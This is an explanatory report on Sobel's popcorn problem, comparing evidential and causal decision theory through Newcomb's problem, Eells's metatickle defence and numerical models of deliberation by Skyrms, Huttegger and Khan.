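# Sobel's popcorn problem and deliberation in evidential decision theory

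## The popcorn case and the two theories that disagree about it

The popcorn problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how a person with given beliefs and desires ought to choose. Someone in a cinema wants popcorn and is almost certain that there is none left, but she also believes that if she does go to buy some, there will almost certainly be some to buy. Two theories of rational choice have opposite implications for whether she should go. Evidential decision theory ranks acts by how good the news of each act would be. It favors going, because the news that she is going would be strong evidence that there is popcorn. Causal decision theory ranks acts by what she can expect them to bring about. It favors staying, because she is almost certain that there is no popcorn and going to the lobby would not cause any to be there.

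Jordan Howard Sobel, a philosopher at the University of Toronto, first told the story in *Notes on decision theory: Old wine in new bottles* (1986), published in the *Australasian Journal of Philosophy*. He quoted it, with cuts, in *Metatickles and Ratificationism* (1986), his paper for that year's meeting of the Philosophy of Science Association, to argue against Ellery Eells. Eells had defended evidential decision theory by arguing that an agent who monitors her own beliefs and desires will end up choosing as causal decision theory prescribes (the "metatickle" defence). He replied in *The Popcorn Problem* (1989), denying that the case is a counterexample. Sobel returned to problems of the same type in *Non-dominance, third person and non-action newcomb problems, and metatickles* (1991), and the article that introduced the story became a chapter of his collected essays, *Taking Chances*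 (1994).

### Two ways of weighting an outcome

Both theories start from a table whose rows are the acts open to the agent and whose columns are the states the world might be in. Each cell holds an outcome and a number for how much the agent values it. Sobel calls that number the outcome's desirability, a term he takes from Richard Jeffrey, whose *The Logic of Decision* (1965) is the classic statement of the evidential theory. In both theories, the expected value of an act is a weighted average of the desirabilities along its row, but the theories differ over the weights.

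Jeffrey weights each outcome by the probability of the state given the act. Writing *D* for desirability and *P* for probability, the evidential expected value of an act *A* is

$$V(A) = \sum_i D(S_i \& A)\, P(S_i \mid A)$$

where the conditional probability $P(S_i \mid A)$ equals $P(S_i \& A)/P(A)$. This quantity measures how strongly the act, considered as a piece of information, points to the state. It takes no account of why the act points there. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, describes the result as an act's "news value": the agent prefers one proposition to another just in case she would rather learn that it is true.

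Causal decision theory uses the probability of the state by itself:

$$U(A) = \sum_i D(S_i \& A)\, P(S_i)$$

The formula makes sense only if the act does not influence the states. It comes from David Lewis, who took each state to be a complete hypothesis about how the things the agent cares about depend causally on what she does. Other causal theorists weight outcomes by the probability of a conditional, "if I did *A*, this state would obtain". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, the rival versions make the same recommendations wherever a case meets their background assumptions, and the popcorn case is simple enough for Lewis's formula.

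Usually the two theories agree. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* has a student who is 90% confident of passing an exam if she studies and 20% confident if she does not. She values passing after study at 1, failing after study at −8, passing without study at 5 and failing without study at −2. Studying then has an evidential value of 0.1 and not studying a value of −0.6. A causal theorist also tells her to study, because studying is evidence of passing only insofar as it helps her to pass. (She has to describe the states differently, since "I will pass" is something the student influences.)

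Lewis wrote that evidential decision theory commends "an irrational policy of managing the news" when an act is evidence about a state that it does nothing to cause.

### Newcomb's problem

The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or take both. A predictor has already forecast her choice, and he put the million in the opaque box only if he forecast that she would take that box alone. She knows all this, and she thinks the predictor is very accurate.

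| | Million in the opaque box | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, works the case for a predictor who is right nine times in ten. Let desirability equal dollars. The million is 90% probable given that she takes one box and 10% probable given that she takes both, so

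$$V(\text{one box}) = 0.9 \times 1{,}000{,}000 + 0.1 \times 0 = 900{,}000$$

$$V(\text{both boxes}) = 0.1 \times 1{,}001{,}000 + 0.9 \times 1{,}000 = 101{,}000$$

By the evidential rule she should take one box, and by a wide margin.

For the causal calculation, let *p* be her probability that the million is in the box. Her choice cannot affect whether it is there, so taking one box is worth 1,000,000*p* and taking both is worth 1,000,000*p* + 1,000. Taking both is worth 1,000 more whatever *p* is, so the causal theorist takes both boxes without having to estimate *p*.

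That last point holds because taking both boxes is a dominant act, one that is better than every alternative whatever the state of the world. In each column of the table, the figure in the bottom row is larger. Dominance settles a choice only if the act has no influence on which column is true. Not studying is also dominant in the student's table (5 against 1 if she passes, −2 against −8 if she fails), but it would be a mistake for her to rely on this, because not studying makes her more likely to fail. In Newcomb's problem the contents of the boxes are already fixed, so this objection does not apply to the argument from dominance.

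Philosophers still disagree about the answer. Defenders of taking one box point out that people who do so nearly always leave with $1 million, while people who take both nearly always leave with $1,000. Defenders of taking both boxes reply that the first group already had the million in front of them before they chose, and would have had $1,000 more by taking both. Schwarz also relays an argument about a friend who has seen inside the opaque box and wants the agent to do well. The friend will advise taking both boxes whether the opaque box is full or empty. The agent therefore knows what the advice would be without hearing it, and might as well follow it.

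Nozick presented Newcomb's problem as a clash between the principle of dominance and the principle of maximizing expected utility. In a 1972 letter to Lewis, Robert Stalnaker proposed a way of computing expected utility that agrees with dominance, and Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed the idea in 1978. From then on the dispute was between two conceptions of expected utility. Sobel observes that once the dispute has this form, it is incidental that taking both boxes is the dominant act. The causal theorist needs only a case where the evidential theory recommends one act and a different act is plainly rational, whether or not the rational act is dominant.

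### The popcorn story

In Sobel's first-person story, he is in a cinema and wants popcorn very much, but he is nearly sure that the vendor has sold out, so he has decided not to go to the lobby. He is also nearly sure that the word POPCORN!!! flashes on the screen, too fast for anyone to notice consciously, when and only when there is popcorn for sale. He considers himself highly suggestible, and he is nearly sure that he will change his mind and go to the lobby if and only if the hidden signal moves him to.

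Given these beliefs, he thinks it very unlikely that he will go, and far less likely that he will go and find no popcorn. Hardly anything except the signal would get him out of his seat, and the signal appears only when there is popcorn. His going would therefore be a near-certain sign of popcorn, and his staying a near-certain sign that there is none.

The availability of popcorn causes the signal, and the signal causes the moviegoer to stand up. An observer who saw him stand up could therefore infer that popcorn is available, much as one infers rain from umbrellas, but his standing up does not cause it to be available.

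The case does not need the subliminal signal. Sobel adds that the same probabilities could rest on quite different beliefs, for example that the theatre manager predicts his customers very reliably and stocks the counter to sell as much popcorn as possible with as little waste as possible. There is then popcorn if the manager predicted that this customer would come out, and none otherwise. In this variant the manager corresponds to Newcomb's predictor and the popcorn to the million. Like the money, the popcorn is already there or not before the customer chooses.

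Sobel gives the values in words:

| | Popcorn | No popcorn |
|---|---|---|
| Go | very good | very bad |
| Stay | bad | so-so |

Going is better than staying if there is popcorn, and worse if there is none. Neither act is dominant, which is how the case differs from Newcomb's problem. Nor does it help to imagine a well-informed friend who has looked in the lobby, because the friend would advise going only if there was popcorn, so the agent cannot work out the advice in advance. She can only consider how probable each state is, and she is almost certain there is no popcorn.

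### A version with numbers

Sobel assigns no figures. His probabilities are "nearly 1" and "nearly 0", and he asks only that they lie near enough to those limits for his comparisons to hold. The following numbers are an illustration that fits his description. Let going be worth 10 with popcorn and −10 without it, and let staying be worth −2 with popcorn and 0 without it. The agent's probabilities for the four combinations of act and state are these:

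| | Popcorn | No popcorn | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 0.019 | 0.001 | 0.020 |
| Stay | 0.010 | 0.970 | 0.980 |
| Total | 0.029 | 0.971 | 1 |

Popcorn has a probability of 0.019/0.020 = 0.95 given that she goes, and of 0.010/0.980, or about 0.01, given that she stays. Its overall probability is 0.029. The evidential values are

$$V(\text{go}) = 0.95 \times 10 + 0.05 \times (-10) = 9$$

$$V(\text{stay}) \approx 0.01 \times (-2) + 0.99 \times 0 \approx -0.02$$

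and the causal values are

$$U(\text{go}) = 0.029 \times 10 + 0.971 \times (-10) = -9.42$$

$$U(\text{stay}) = 0.029 \times (-2) + 0.971 \times 0 \approx -0.06$$

With the same table and beliefs, going scores about 9 points higher than not going under one formula and more than 9 points lower under the other.

It may look inconsistent to hold that going is strong evidence of popcorn while popcorn remains so improbable. The two fit together because going is itself improbable. The overall probability of popcorn is an average of the two conditional probabilities, weighted by how likely each act is:

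$$0.95 \times 0.02 + \frac{0.010}{0.980} \times 0.98 = 0.019 + 0.010 = 0.029$$

The high figure, 0.95, gets a weight of only one fiftieth. Similarly, a ringing smoke alarm would be strong evidence of fire, but a person who hears no alarm has no reason to think the building is burning.

Out of a thousand such evenings in the proportions of the table, there is popcorn on 29, and she goes on 19 of those. On the 971 evenings without popcorn, she goes once. Going is therefore more than 600 times as frequent on popcorn evenings as on the others, so learning that she is going would turn her initial odds of about 33 to 1 against popcorn into odds of 19 to 1 in favour.

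Both sides can argue from the same thousand evenings. A defender of the evidential theory can point out that 19 of the 20 evenings on which she goes end with popcorn. A causal theorist can reply that on 970 of the 980 evenings on which she stays, a trip to the lobby would have been wasted. In the similar dispute about rich one-boxers in Newcomb's problem, causal theorists can say that the act they favour would have been better every time. They can't say that here, because on ten of the evenings she stayed, she missed popcorn that was there. Sobel's case for staying rests entirely on her being nearly sure that there is no popcorn, which he regards as plainly sufficient.

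How sure does she have to be? If there is popcorn, going beats staying by 12 points (10 against −2). If there is none, staying beats going by 10 (0 against −10). With *p* as the overall probability of popcorn, causal decision theory favours going only if

$$12p > 10(1 - p), \quad \text{that is,} \quad p > \frac{10}{22} = \frac{5}{11} \approx 0.455$$

Her overall probability of popcorn is 0.029, far below 5/11, so the conflict does not depend on fine tuning. With the same values, going is the better act under evidential decision theory if the probability of popcorn given that she goes exceeds one half. The theories therefore disagree whenever popcorn is less probable than 5/11 overall but more probable than not given that she goes.

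Newcomb's problem has no such threshold. Causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes there, whatever the agent comes to believe about whether the million is in the box. In the popcorn case, its recommendation depends on her credence about the lobby and would reverse if that credence rose above 5/11. This difference matters for the dispute with Eells, whose defence of the evidential theory relies on the agent's beliefs changing while she deliberates.

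## Eells's metatickle defence, Sobel's objection and Eells's reply

Eells thought that an agent who knows her own mind can follow evidential decision theory, whose formula does not mention causation, and still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. He did not defend taking only one. An older, simpler version of this defence of evidential decision theory relied on bodily sensations.

### From tickles to metatickles

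Suppose that a gene causes both a craving for cigarettes and lung disease, while smoking itself does no harm. Smoking is then a sign of the gene, and evidential decision theory seems to advise people who would enjoy smoking to abstain. But someone who feels the craving already has the evidence. She has learned that she probably carries the gene, and lighting a cigarette would tell her nothing further. Her craving is a "tickle", a felt sign of the hidden cause of her act. Huttegger gives Newcomb's problem a literal tickle, which the agent feels in her left little finger if and only if the predictor has put the million in the box. Writing *T* for the tickle, *M* for the million and *A* for either of her acts,

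$$P(M \mid T \& A) = P(M \mid T)$$

Philosophers say that the tickle screens off the act from the state, meaning that once she knows about the tickle, her act gives her no further evidence about the million. The evidential formula then gives the states the same weights for both acts, so taking both boxes has an expected value $1,000 higher than taking one.

A tickle would also resolve the popcorn case. If the flashing word gave the moviegoer a recognizable itch to stand up, she would know whether there was popcorn by whether she felt the itch. Evidential and causal decision theory would then both recommend going only if she felt it. But in Sobel's case the word flashes too quickly for her to notice, so she has no sensation from which to infer whether there is popcorn.

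Some years before Sobel's story, Eells argued that a sophisticated agent doesn't need the sensation because she has a metatickle, which is her knowledge of her own beliefs and desires. His argument starts from the correlation between act and state. They presumably have a common cause, something about the agent's mind that leads her to choose as she does and also enables the predictor to foresee her choice. In a passage from *Rational Decision and Causality* (1982) that Huttegger quotes, Eells assumes that the common cause leads a rational person to act only by giving her beliefs and desires in light of which the act comes out best. He also assumes that she believes this about herself.

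Now add that she knows what her beliefs and desires are, and let *R* be a full description of them. Whatever the common cause had to contribute to her choice, it has contributed through *R*. Her choice can therefore tell her nothing about the cause that *R* has not told her already, and so nothing more about the state. For a state *S* and two acts *A* and *B*,

$$P(S \mid A \& R) = P(S \mid B \& R)$$

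This is state-act independence, meaning that her act is no evidence about the state. The conditional probabilities in the evidential formula then equal the unconditional probability of the state, which the causal formula uses, so the two theories must agree.

### How much self-knowledge is fair to assume?

Many people do not know their own beliefs and desires this well, and some may not act on them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Lewis and John Pollock objected that a theory of rational choice should apply to these agents too. For an agent without the metatickle, the correlation in Newcomb's problem remains, and evidential decision theory still recommends taking one box. Eells took this objection seriously, and Sobel quotes him as calling it "desirable" that a decision theory apply to "less sophisticated agents".

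The usual reply is that a theory should be judged by what it recommends to agents who can apply it properly. Huttegger says that the aim is to compare the best versions of the two theories, and that it is natural in such a comparison to let the agent use all the information she could get by thinking. That seems fair for comparing ideals, but causal decision theory still has an advantage, since its advice in Newcomb's problem is the same whether or not people know themselves.

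An ideal decision maker may also not need this much self-knowledge. Armendt (1988), in *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory*, imagines an agent who is otherwise ideal but believes that space aliens influence a random 1% of her choices, in a way she cannot detect beforehand. She never knows that a particular choice depends only on her beliefs and desires, so Eells's assumption fails for her even in the 99% of cases where the aliens do not interfere. Armendt thinks it absurd to say that decision theory offers her no guidance in those cases.

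Eells's 1982 argument also relied on the causal assumption that a common cause forms a "conjunctive fork" with its effects, meaning that the effects are independent of each other once we know whether the cause occurred. Some common causes do not meet this condition. For example, a single collision can send two billiard balls off in linked directions, so someone who knows about the collision still learns something about one ball by watching the other. In *Common Causes and Decision Theory*, Eells and Sober (1986) defend the evidential theory without assuming a conjunctive fork. They contend that the theory's presuppositions concern rational deliberation and not the nature of causality.

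One of those presuppositions is about slips, in which a person chooses one thing and does another. Her self-knowledge covers only the choice. If she thinks she is more likely to slip into an act when the state is favourable, her act is again evidence about the state, however well she knows her own mind. Eells and Sober therefore require her to believe that the direction of any slip is random with respect to the outcome. They argue that an agent who expected her act to match the outcome whatever she decided should not regard her situation as one for rational decision.

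Armendt accepts this for the extreme case, but points out that slips can be lopsided without making the act inevitable. Eells and Sober reply that standards of rational choice apply less as the slips become more lopsided, so evidential decision theory fails only to the extent that no decision theory should be used. Armendt doubts that the appropriateness of rational choice comes in degrees. Even if it does, he says, evidential decision theory still fails in problems where rational choice is appropriate to a considerable degree, and this seems right.

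### Deliberating until nothing changes

Paul Horwich found a different gap. An agent may know that her beliefs and desires cause her choice without knowing how they do. For example, she may be unsure whether she is the kind of person who maximizes expected value. Two people with identical beliefs and desires could then choose differently, and the predictor might have detected which kind of person each of them is. Her choice would therefore give her evidence that *R* does not include.

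The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Eells's 1984 paper, *Metatickles and the Dynamics of Deliberation*, as his answer to Horwich. In this version of the defence, the agent learns about herself by watching herself deliberate. She works out the desirability of each act and leans tentatively towards one. This leaning is new information, so she takes it into account, recalculates the desirabilities and adjusts her leaning. She repeats this until her desirabilities, beliefs and inclinations all stop changing. Eells maintained that by then she will not regard her acts as evidence about anything she believes they do not influence.

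In Newcomb's problem this would be enough. Let *a* be the probability of the million given that she takes one box, and *b* its probability given that she takes both. Then

$$V(\text{one box}) - V(\text{both boxes}) = 1{,}000{,}000\,(a - b) - 1{,}000$$

With the predictor who is right nine times in ten, *a* − *b* starts at 0.8, and the expected value of taking one box is $799,000 higher than that of taking both. As knowing her own leanings gives her the evidence that her act would have given her, *a* and *b* move closer together. Taking both boxes has the higher expected value only once they differ by less than 0.001. This is a demanding condition, because even a slight remaining correlation can favour taking one box.

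### Sobel's objection

Sobel calls it "a good question" whether deliberation ends in state-act independence, but grants for the sake of argument that it does. He denies that independence is enough. It guarantees that evidential and causal decision theory will agree at the end of deliberation, given whatever beliefs the agent then has. But it guarantees that they will agree on the *right* act only if that act is dominant, since a dominant act is best on any beliefs. Where no act is dominant, whether they agree on the right act depends on which beliefs she has ended up with.

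When the moviegoer starts deliberating, going is far more desirable than staying (about 9 against roughly zero, in the figures used earlier). She knows she is a committed maximizer of desirability, so this result makes her think she is more likely to go. Going is a sign of popcorn, so popcorn now seems more likely too. She calculates again and going still looks best, so she becomes more confident that she will go. If the earlier conditional probabilities stay fixed throughout, her probability of popcorn rises from 0.029 to 0.48 by the time she is 50% sure of going, and to 0.94 by the time she is 99% sure.

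If the process also removes the correlation between her act and the popcorn, as Eells wants, she ends nearly sure that there is popcorn, even supposing that she stays in her seat. Going is the most desirable act, in Sobel's words, "in the beginning, all along, and in the end". Yet she began nearly sure that there was nothing to buy, and nobody has told her anything about the lobby since. Sobel concludes that staying was the rational act and that Eells's procedure would never have led her to it.

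Sobel thinks nobody had noticed this because of Newcomb's problem, in which the right answer, according to causal decision theory, is a dominant act. A method of deliberation can therefore leave the agent with almost any opinion about the boxes and still reach that answer. He suggests that Eells might have given up on tickles long before if he had not concentrated on problems of this kind. He also doubts that anyone would have tried tickle defences if philosophers had constructed problems without a dominant act as soon as the dispute became one between two conceptions of expected utility. He does credit the defence with drawing attention to the dynamics of deliberation, a subject he thought of lasting interest. *Defenses and conservative revisions of evidential decision theories* (Sobel 1988) is a revised version of the paper, about twice as long.

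### Two replies open to Eells

In the abstract of his 1989 reply, Eells defends both evidential decision theory and his theory of how probabilities change in deliberation, but he gives no reasons there for denying that the case is a counterexample. The two replies below are therefore reconstructions based on his general position, not reports of the argument in his article.

One reply is that a change of mind produced by calculation is no evidence of the signal. If the moviegoer leans towards going to the lobby because of a calculation she has just done, she knows that the calculation caused the leaning, not the screen. She would have done the same calculation on an evening without popcorn, so the leaning should leave her probability of popcorn at 0.029. Going to the lobby because of the calculation then has an evidential value of −9.42, against −0.06 for staying, and these are also the causal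 values. This reply is in the spirit of the metatickle defence, since her knowledge of her own reasons stops the leaning from being evidence of the signal.

Eells's reply looks strong as an objection to Sobel's description of the process. Sobel lets the agent become more confident that she will go because of her calculations, but keeps treating her going as though the signal had caused it. The reply may not give Eells a stable result, however. If the agent accepts it, works out that staying is better and settles on staying, her calculations would no longer lead her to the lobby. If she went after all, the most likely explanation would again be the signal, so going would again be very good news and the evidential formula would favour it. Eells could appeal to the requirement that slips be random, and say that an agent who expects a hidden signal to overrule her choice is not facing a problem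 of rational decision. Armendt's objection would then apply, because she need not think that the signal leaves her no choice.

The variant with the predicting manager avoids all this, and the reply about calculation fails against it. A manager who predicts his customers reliably will have foreseen their calculations as well as their impulses. So a customer who discovers that her calculations are leading her to the lobby has learned what he was trying to predict, and she has good reason to think that he stocked the counter.

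A defender of Eells can then reply that, by the end of deliberation, causal decision theory also favours going. With the figures used earlier, it favours going when the probability of popcorn is above 5/11, and her final probability is far higher. Both theories recommend the same act given the beliefs she has when she acts, so the case does not show them in conflict. This reply is stronger in the manager case than in the signal case, because in the manager case her growing confidence that there is popcorn is a reasonable response to what she has learned about herself.

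The two replies cannot both be right about the same evening, because one denies that she has any reason to become confident that there is popcorn and the other relies on her confidence. But each can be right about different cases. If her leaning towards going is evidence of popcorn, she has learned something and going is sensible. Otherwise, Sobel's process should not have made her more confident.

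### Which beliefs count?

Sobel judges the moviegoer by her initial beliefs, and he maintains his verdict even after deliberation has left her nearly sure that there is popcorn. Jeffrey, in a passage that Huttegger quotes, says instead that an agent acts in the light of her credences and desirabilities at the end of deliberation. Armendt, who defends causal decision theory, also says that an agent should use any new information she acquires before choosing, including what she learns by observing her own deliberation.

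Still, the sun coming out is evidence about the weather. An agent's final beliefs deserve this authority only if she had good reason for each change that led to them, and the moviegoer has only applied a rule and noticed herself obeying it. That is poor evidence about whether there is popcorn in the lobby when the signal is her only link to the popcorn, though it is good evidence in the case with the manager.

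The basis of her first opinion also matters. In Sobel's story she has decided to stay *because* she thinks the vendor has sold out. In the manager's theatre it is more natural to suppose that she thinks the counter is bare because she expects to stay and expects the manager to have foreseen it. If her opinion rests on an expectation about her own conduct, she should give it up when she gives up the expectation. The same table of probabilities fits both versions, so it can't show which belief supports which. Sobel treats the two versions as interchangeable, but his claim that staying is plainly rational is much easier to accept in the signal version than in the manager version.

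The two theories still disagree in the case with the manager. A second customer with the same initial beliefs and desires and equal self-knowledge might maximize causal expected utility instead. She would calculate that staying is better, lean towards staying, become surer still that there is no popcorn, and stay. If the manager has predicted both women correctly, each ends up with a true belief about whether there is popcorn in the lobby, but only the first gets any. An evidential theorist may well count that in favour of going, but it does not help Eells, who set out to show that a self-aware evidential agent chooses as a causal agent would.

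In 1991 Sobel restated his case as a claim about two such ideal agents. He conceded that evidential and causal maximizers who attend to their metatickles can plausibly be expected to agree, but argued that even ideal ones would act differently in some Newcomb-like problems where no act is dominant. He also added cases in which nobody is deliberating about their own act. A companion in the next seat, for example, might share the moviegoer's beliefs and wish her well. He should hope to see her stand up if what he should want depends on what would be good news, but if it depends on effects, he should hope that she stays seated and is spared a wasted trip. Her metatickles cannot help him unless he can read her mind. Sobel thought such cases relevant because a good theory of rational choice should fit smoothly into a good theory of what it is rational to want. By 1994, according to the Stanford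 Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he had concluded that even where Eells's procedure leads an evidential agent to the right act, it does so for the wrong reasons.

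## What models of deliberation imply for the popcorn case

Sobel described the moviegoer's deliberation in words. To check his account with numbers, we need a rule for how each calculation changes her confidence that she will go, and an assumption about whether and how the probability of popcorn given each act changes as she deliberates.

### Skyrms's rule and indecision in Newcomb's problem

The philosopher Brian Skyrms proposed a rule for the agent's confidence in 1982. The probability that she will choose an act rises while its current expected value is higher than the alternative's, falls while it is lower, and stays the same while the two are equal. For an evidential deliberator in the cinema,

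$$\frac{d}{dt}P(\text{go}) > 0 \quad \text{exactly when} \quad V(\text{go}) > V(\text{stay})$$

A causal deliberator follows the same rule with *U* in place of *V*. According to Huttegger, the rule suits an agent who treats an act's current expected value as her best estimate of its final value. She expects to choose whichever act looks best when deliberation ends, so she becomes more confident that she will choose the act that looks best now.

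Harper (1993), in *Dynamic Deliberation*, states the rule for any number of acts. The "status quo" is the average value of the agent's acts, weighted by how likely she currently is to choose each one. A rule "seeks the good" if it raises an act's probability only when that act is worth more than the status quo, and raises the total probability of all such acts. Many rules meet this description and differ only in speed and detail. Skyrms showed that if one of them leaves the agent's probabilities unchanged, so do the others.

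The simplest assumption is that the conditional probabilities of the states given the acts stay fixed during deliberation. The agent learns which act she is likelier to choose, but each act remains as strong evidence of the state as before. In Newcomb's problem, the million stays very probable given one box and very improbable given two, so an evidential deliberator almost always ends up taking one box. Huttegger points out that this assumption excludes the metatickle, which should bring the two conditional probabilities together.

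Skyrms built this into a model by making the gap between them depend on her act probability. The gap is wide while she is undecided and closes as she becomes certain of either act. For example, suppose the gap is 3.2*x*(1 − *x*), where *x* is her probability of taking both boxes. It is then 0.8 when she is evenly divided and zero when she is certain. As before, taking one box has the higher evidential value unless the gap is below 0.001.

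Suppose she starts evenly divided. Taking one box looks far better, so *x* falls and the gap narrows. When *x* reaches about 0.0003, the gap is exactly 0.001 and the acts are equally good. If *x* fell further, taking both boxes would look better and *x* would rise again, so deliberation stops there. She is 99.97% sure that she will take one box but, in Skyrms's words, which Huttegger quotes, "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts". In this illustration, she ends up taking both boxes only if she starts out more than 99.97% sure that she will. Causal decision theory never permits taking one box, so it still disagrees with evidential decision theory.

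### Eells's urgency and Huttegger's alternative

Eells responded in 1984 by giving up Skyrms's rule. He kept the assumption that the gap closes as the agent becomes certain, but added that she may feel some urgency to act. The sooner she wants a decision, the more she avoids states of indecision late in her deliberation. Eells argued that an evidential deliberator of this kind takes both boxes.

Huttegger objects that the metatickle defence was supposed to change evidential decision theory as little as possible. Whether someone rushes or procrastinates is not part of the preferences from which the theory calculates expected value, so Eells had in effect designed a new theory. Huttegger also doubts that urgency alone would lead an agent to take two boxes rather than one. This doubt seems justified, because an agent who is in a hurry and 99.97% sure of taking one box could easily take it.

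Huttegger thinks the mistake lies in the assumption Eells kept, that finishing deliberation is the same as becoming certain of one's act. Deliberation might also end in indecision. The assumption also lets Skyrms's deliberator stop deliberating while her act is still evidence about the boxes, which a complete metatickle should prevent.

His own model therefore treats the two conditional probabilities as separate variables. They move towards each other whenever they differ, however confident the agent is about her act, and once equal they stay equal. Her act probability follows Skyrms's rule. Someone who starts with a 0.9 probability of the million given one box and 0.1 given two will lean towards one box at first, but the gap between the two probabilities keeps shrinking. When it reaches 0.001, the acts are equally good. As she goes on examining her attitudes, it shrinks further, taking both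 boxes becomes the better act, and her probability of doing so then rises towards 1.

Huttegger asks why a sophisticated agent would stop thinking merely because two acts were tied, when more thought might still uncover something relevant. Even if she did stop, the slightest further narrowing of the gap would break the tie in favour of two boxes. She would switch to two boxes once the gap became small enough, even if it never closed completely.

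### The moviegoer with fixed conditional probabilities

The calculations for the popcorn case from here on are original to this report and use the illustrative numbers given earlier. The probability of popcorn is *p* given that she goes and *q* given that she stays. Initially, *p* is 0.95, *q* is about 0.01, and her probability of going is 0.02.

If *p* and *q* stay fixed, going always has an evidential value about 9 points higher than staying, so her probability of going climbs towards 1. Her overall probability of popcorn climbs with it, from 0.029 towards 0.95. The "Darwin dynamic", one of the rules Harper discusses, works in definite stages, at each of which it multiplies the probability of an act by that act's value divided by the value of the status quo. The rule needs positive values, so the calculation adds 10 to every desirability, which leaves the differences between acts unchanged.

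| Stage | Probability of going | Probability of popcorn | Causal value of going minus staying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.03 | −9.4 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.13 | −7.2 |
| 5 | 0.34 | 0.33 | −2.8 |
| 6 | 0.49 | 0.47 | +0.4 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.74 | +6.3 |
| 14 | 0.99 | 0.94 | +10.8 |

The last column uses her revised beliefs at each stage. It turns positive once her probability of going passes about 0.47, because her probability of popcorn then passes 5/11. After that, a causal theorist who shared her beliefs would also go.

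A causal deliberator with the same starting beliefs moves towards staying, because causal decision theory initially favours it by 9.4 points. Her probability of popcorn falls to about 0.01, and she stays. Two people who differ only in how they evaluate acts therefore end up doing different things. Both theories favour going given the evidential deliberator's final beliefs. They disagree given the causal deliberator's final beliefs, where causal decision theory favours staying and evidential decision theory still favours going by about 9 points.

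### Can the conditional probabilities always converge?

Eells would reply that *p* and *q* should not stay fixed. Skyrms (1990) proved in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision* that their convergence cannot be guaranteed for every set of starting beliefs. His example is the Nice Demon, who predicts which of two acts the agent will choose. If he is right, he arranges a reward worth 1 for act 1 or 2 for act 2. The agent is certain that the demon is right, and she starts out giving act 1 a probability of 0.9.

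The agent's probability for a wrong prediction is zero, and deliberation cannot coherently raise it. If it did, someone could get from her, for nothing, a bet that pays $1 if the demon is wrong, and sell it back to her later at a positive price. She would lose money for certain while regarding both deals as fair. So each act remains perfect evidence of the matching state as long as both acts are possible. The evidential values of acts 1 and 2 stay at 1 and 2, while their causal values at the end are 1 and 0 if she settles on act 1, or 0 and 2 if she settles on act 2. Skyrms concludes that no coherent model with continuously changing conditional probabilities can bring the evidential and causal values together from every starting point.

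The Nice Demon resembles the popcorn case with the predicting manager. In both, neither act is dominant, and the agent does well if she acts as predicted, but better with one act than with the other. If the manager were infallible, *p* would stay at 1 and *q* at 0, and an evidential deliberator would go. But Sobel requires only near-certainty, so the proof does not cover his case. Small positive probabilities allow *p* and *q* to converge.

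Skyrms allows that a defender of Eells might deny that a suitably rational agent could have the starting beliefs in his example. The same objection could apply to the moviegoer. She takes herself to be a committed maximizer of desirability, and going is by far the more desirable act, yet she thinks there is only a 2% chance that she will go. These beliefs make sense if she has not yet done the calculation, or if she expects the signal to settle the matter whatever she calculates, but not if she already knows the result and knows that she will act on it. In *Decisions in Dynamic Settings*, Weirich (1986) assumes decision makers who know all *a priori* truths, partly to set aside models in which calculation supplies new information. An agent like that would not start at 0.02 and revise upward.

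### Where the probabilities meet

Suppose that *p* and *q* converge, as in Huttegger's model. Once they are equal, evidential and causal decision theory assign the same values to going and to staying. Both favour going if *p* and *q* are above 5/11 (about 0.455) and staying if they are below it.

If *p* and *q* converge to their midpoint, about 0.48, going to the lobby is worth −0.4 and staying is worth −0.96, so she goes. If they converge to 0.029, her original overall probability of popcorn, she leans towards going at first, then towards staying once *p* has fallen to about one half, and she stays.

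In Newcomb's problem, the agent takes both boxes whatever the meeting point is, because doing so is dominant. Khan notes that the meeting point there affects only how much the agent expects to win.

Khan explains the contrast geometrically, by plotting one conditional probability against the other. Points on the diagonal are beliefs on which act and state are independent, and deliberation moves the agent towards this diagonal. Another line contains the beliefs on which the two acts are equally good. With the agent's act probability as a third dimension, this line becomes what Khan calls the "plane of indifference". In Newcomb's problem, the line consists of the points where the gap between the two conditional probabilities is exactly 0.001, so it runs parallel to the diagonal. The whole diagonal lies on the side where taking two boxes is better, so the agent ends up choosing two boxes wherever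 she reaches it.

The lines cross in Death in Damascus, a case that Gibbard and Harper introduced. Death tells a man in Damascus that he is coming for him tomorrow. Death's appointment book already names the city, on the basis of a very reliable prediction, and the man dies if he is in that city. He can stay or flee to Aleppo. In Khan's version survival is worth 10, death 0, and fleeing costs 1:

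| | The book names Damascus | The book names Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| He stays | 0 (he dies) | 10 (he survives) |
| He flees | 9 (he survives) | −1 (he dies) |

Staying and fleeing are equally good when the probability that Death is in Aleppo given that the traveller stays and the probability given that he flees add up to 0.9. When the two probabilities are equal, this happens at 0.45. If deliberation brings them together above 0.45, he stays, and if it brings them together below 0.45, he flees. Khan thinks they most plausibly meet at their average, since both reflect the reliability of the same prediction. Moving them to their average doesn't change their sum, so it can't change which act is better, and the traveller's starting beliefs determine what he does.

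For the moviegoer, going and staying are equally good when

$$20p - 10 = -2q, \quad \text{that is,} \quad 10p + q = 5$$

This line also crosses the diagonal, at *p* = *q* = 5/11, though at a slant of about 51 degrees. How *p* and *q* converge therefore matters, as it does in Death in Damascus. Khan's proofs cover problems with the structure of Newcomb's problem or of Death in Damascus, and the popcorn case has neither structure. But she remarks that the lines need only intersect, at any angle, and that her analysis could in principle extend to other problems.

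Because of the slant, the side on which the moviegoer starts does not determine her decision, even if *p* and *q* always meet halfway. If *p* had started at 0.80 instead of 0.95, going would still have looked much better at first, but the average would have been 0.405 and she would have stayed. A small change in the desirabilities can also make her stay. If a wasted trip were worth −15 instead of −10, she would go only if the probability of popcorn were above 0.56, and it is 0.48.

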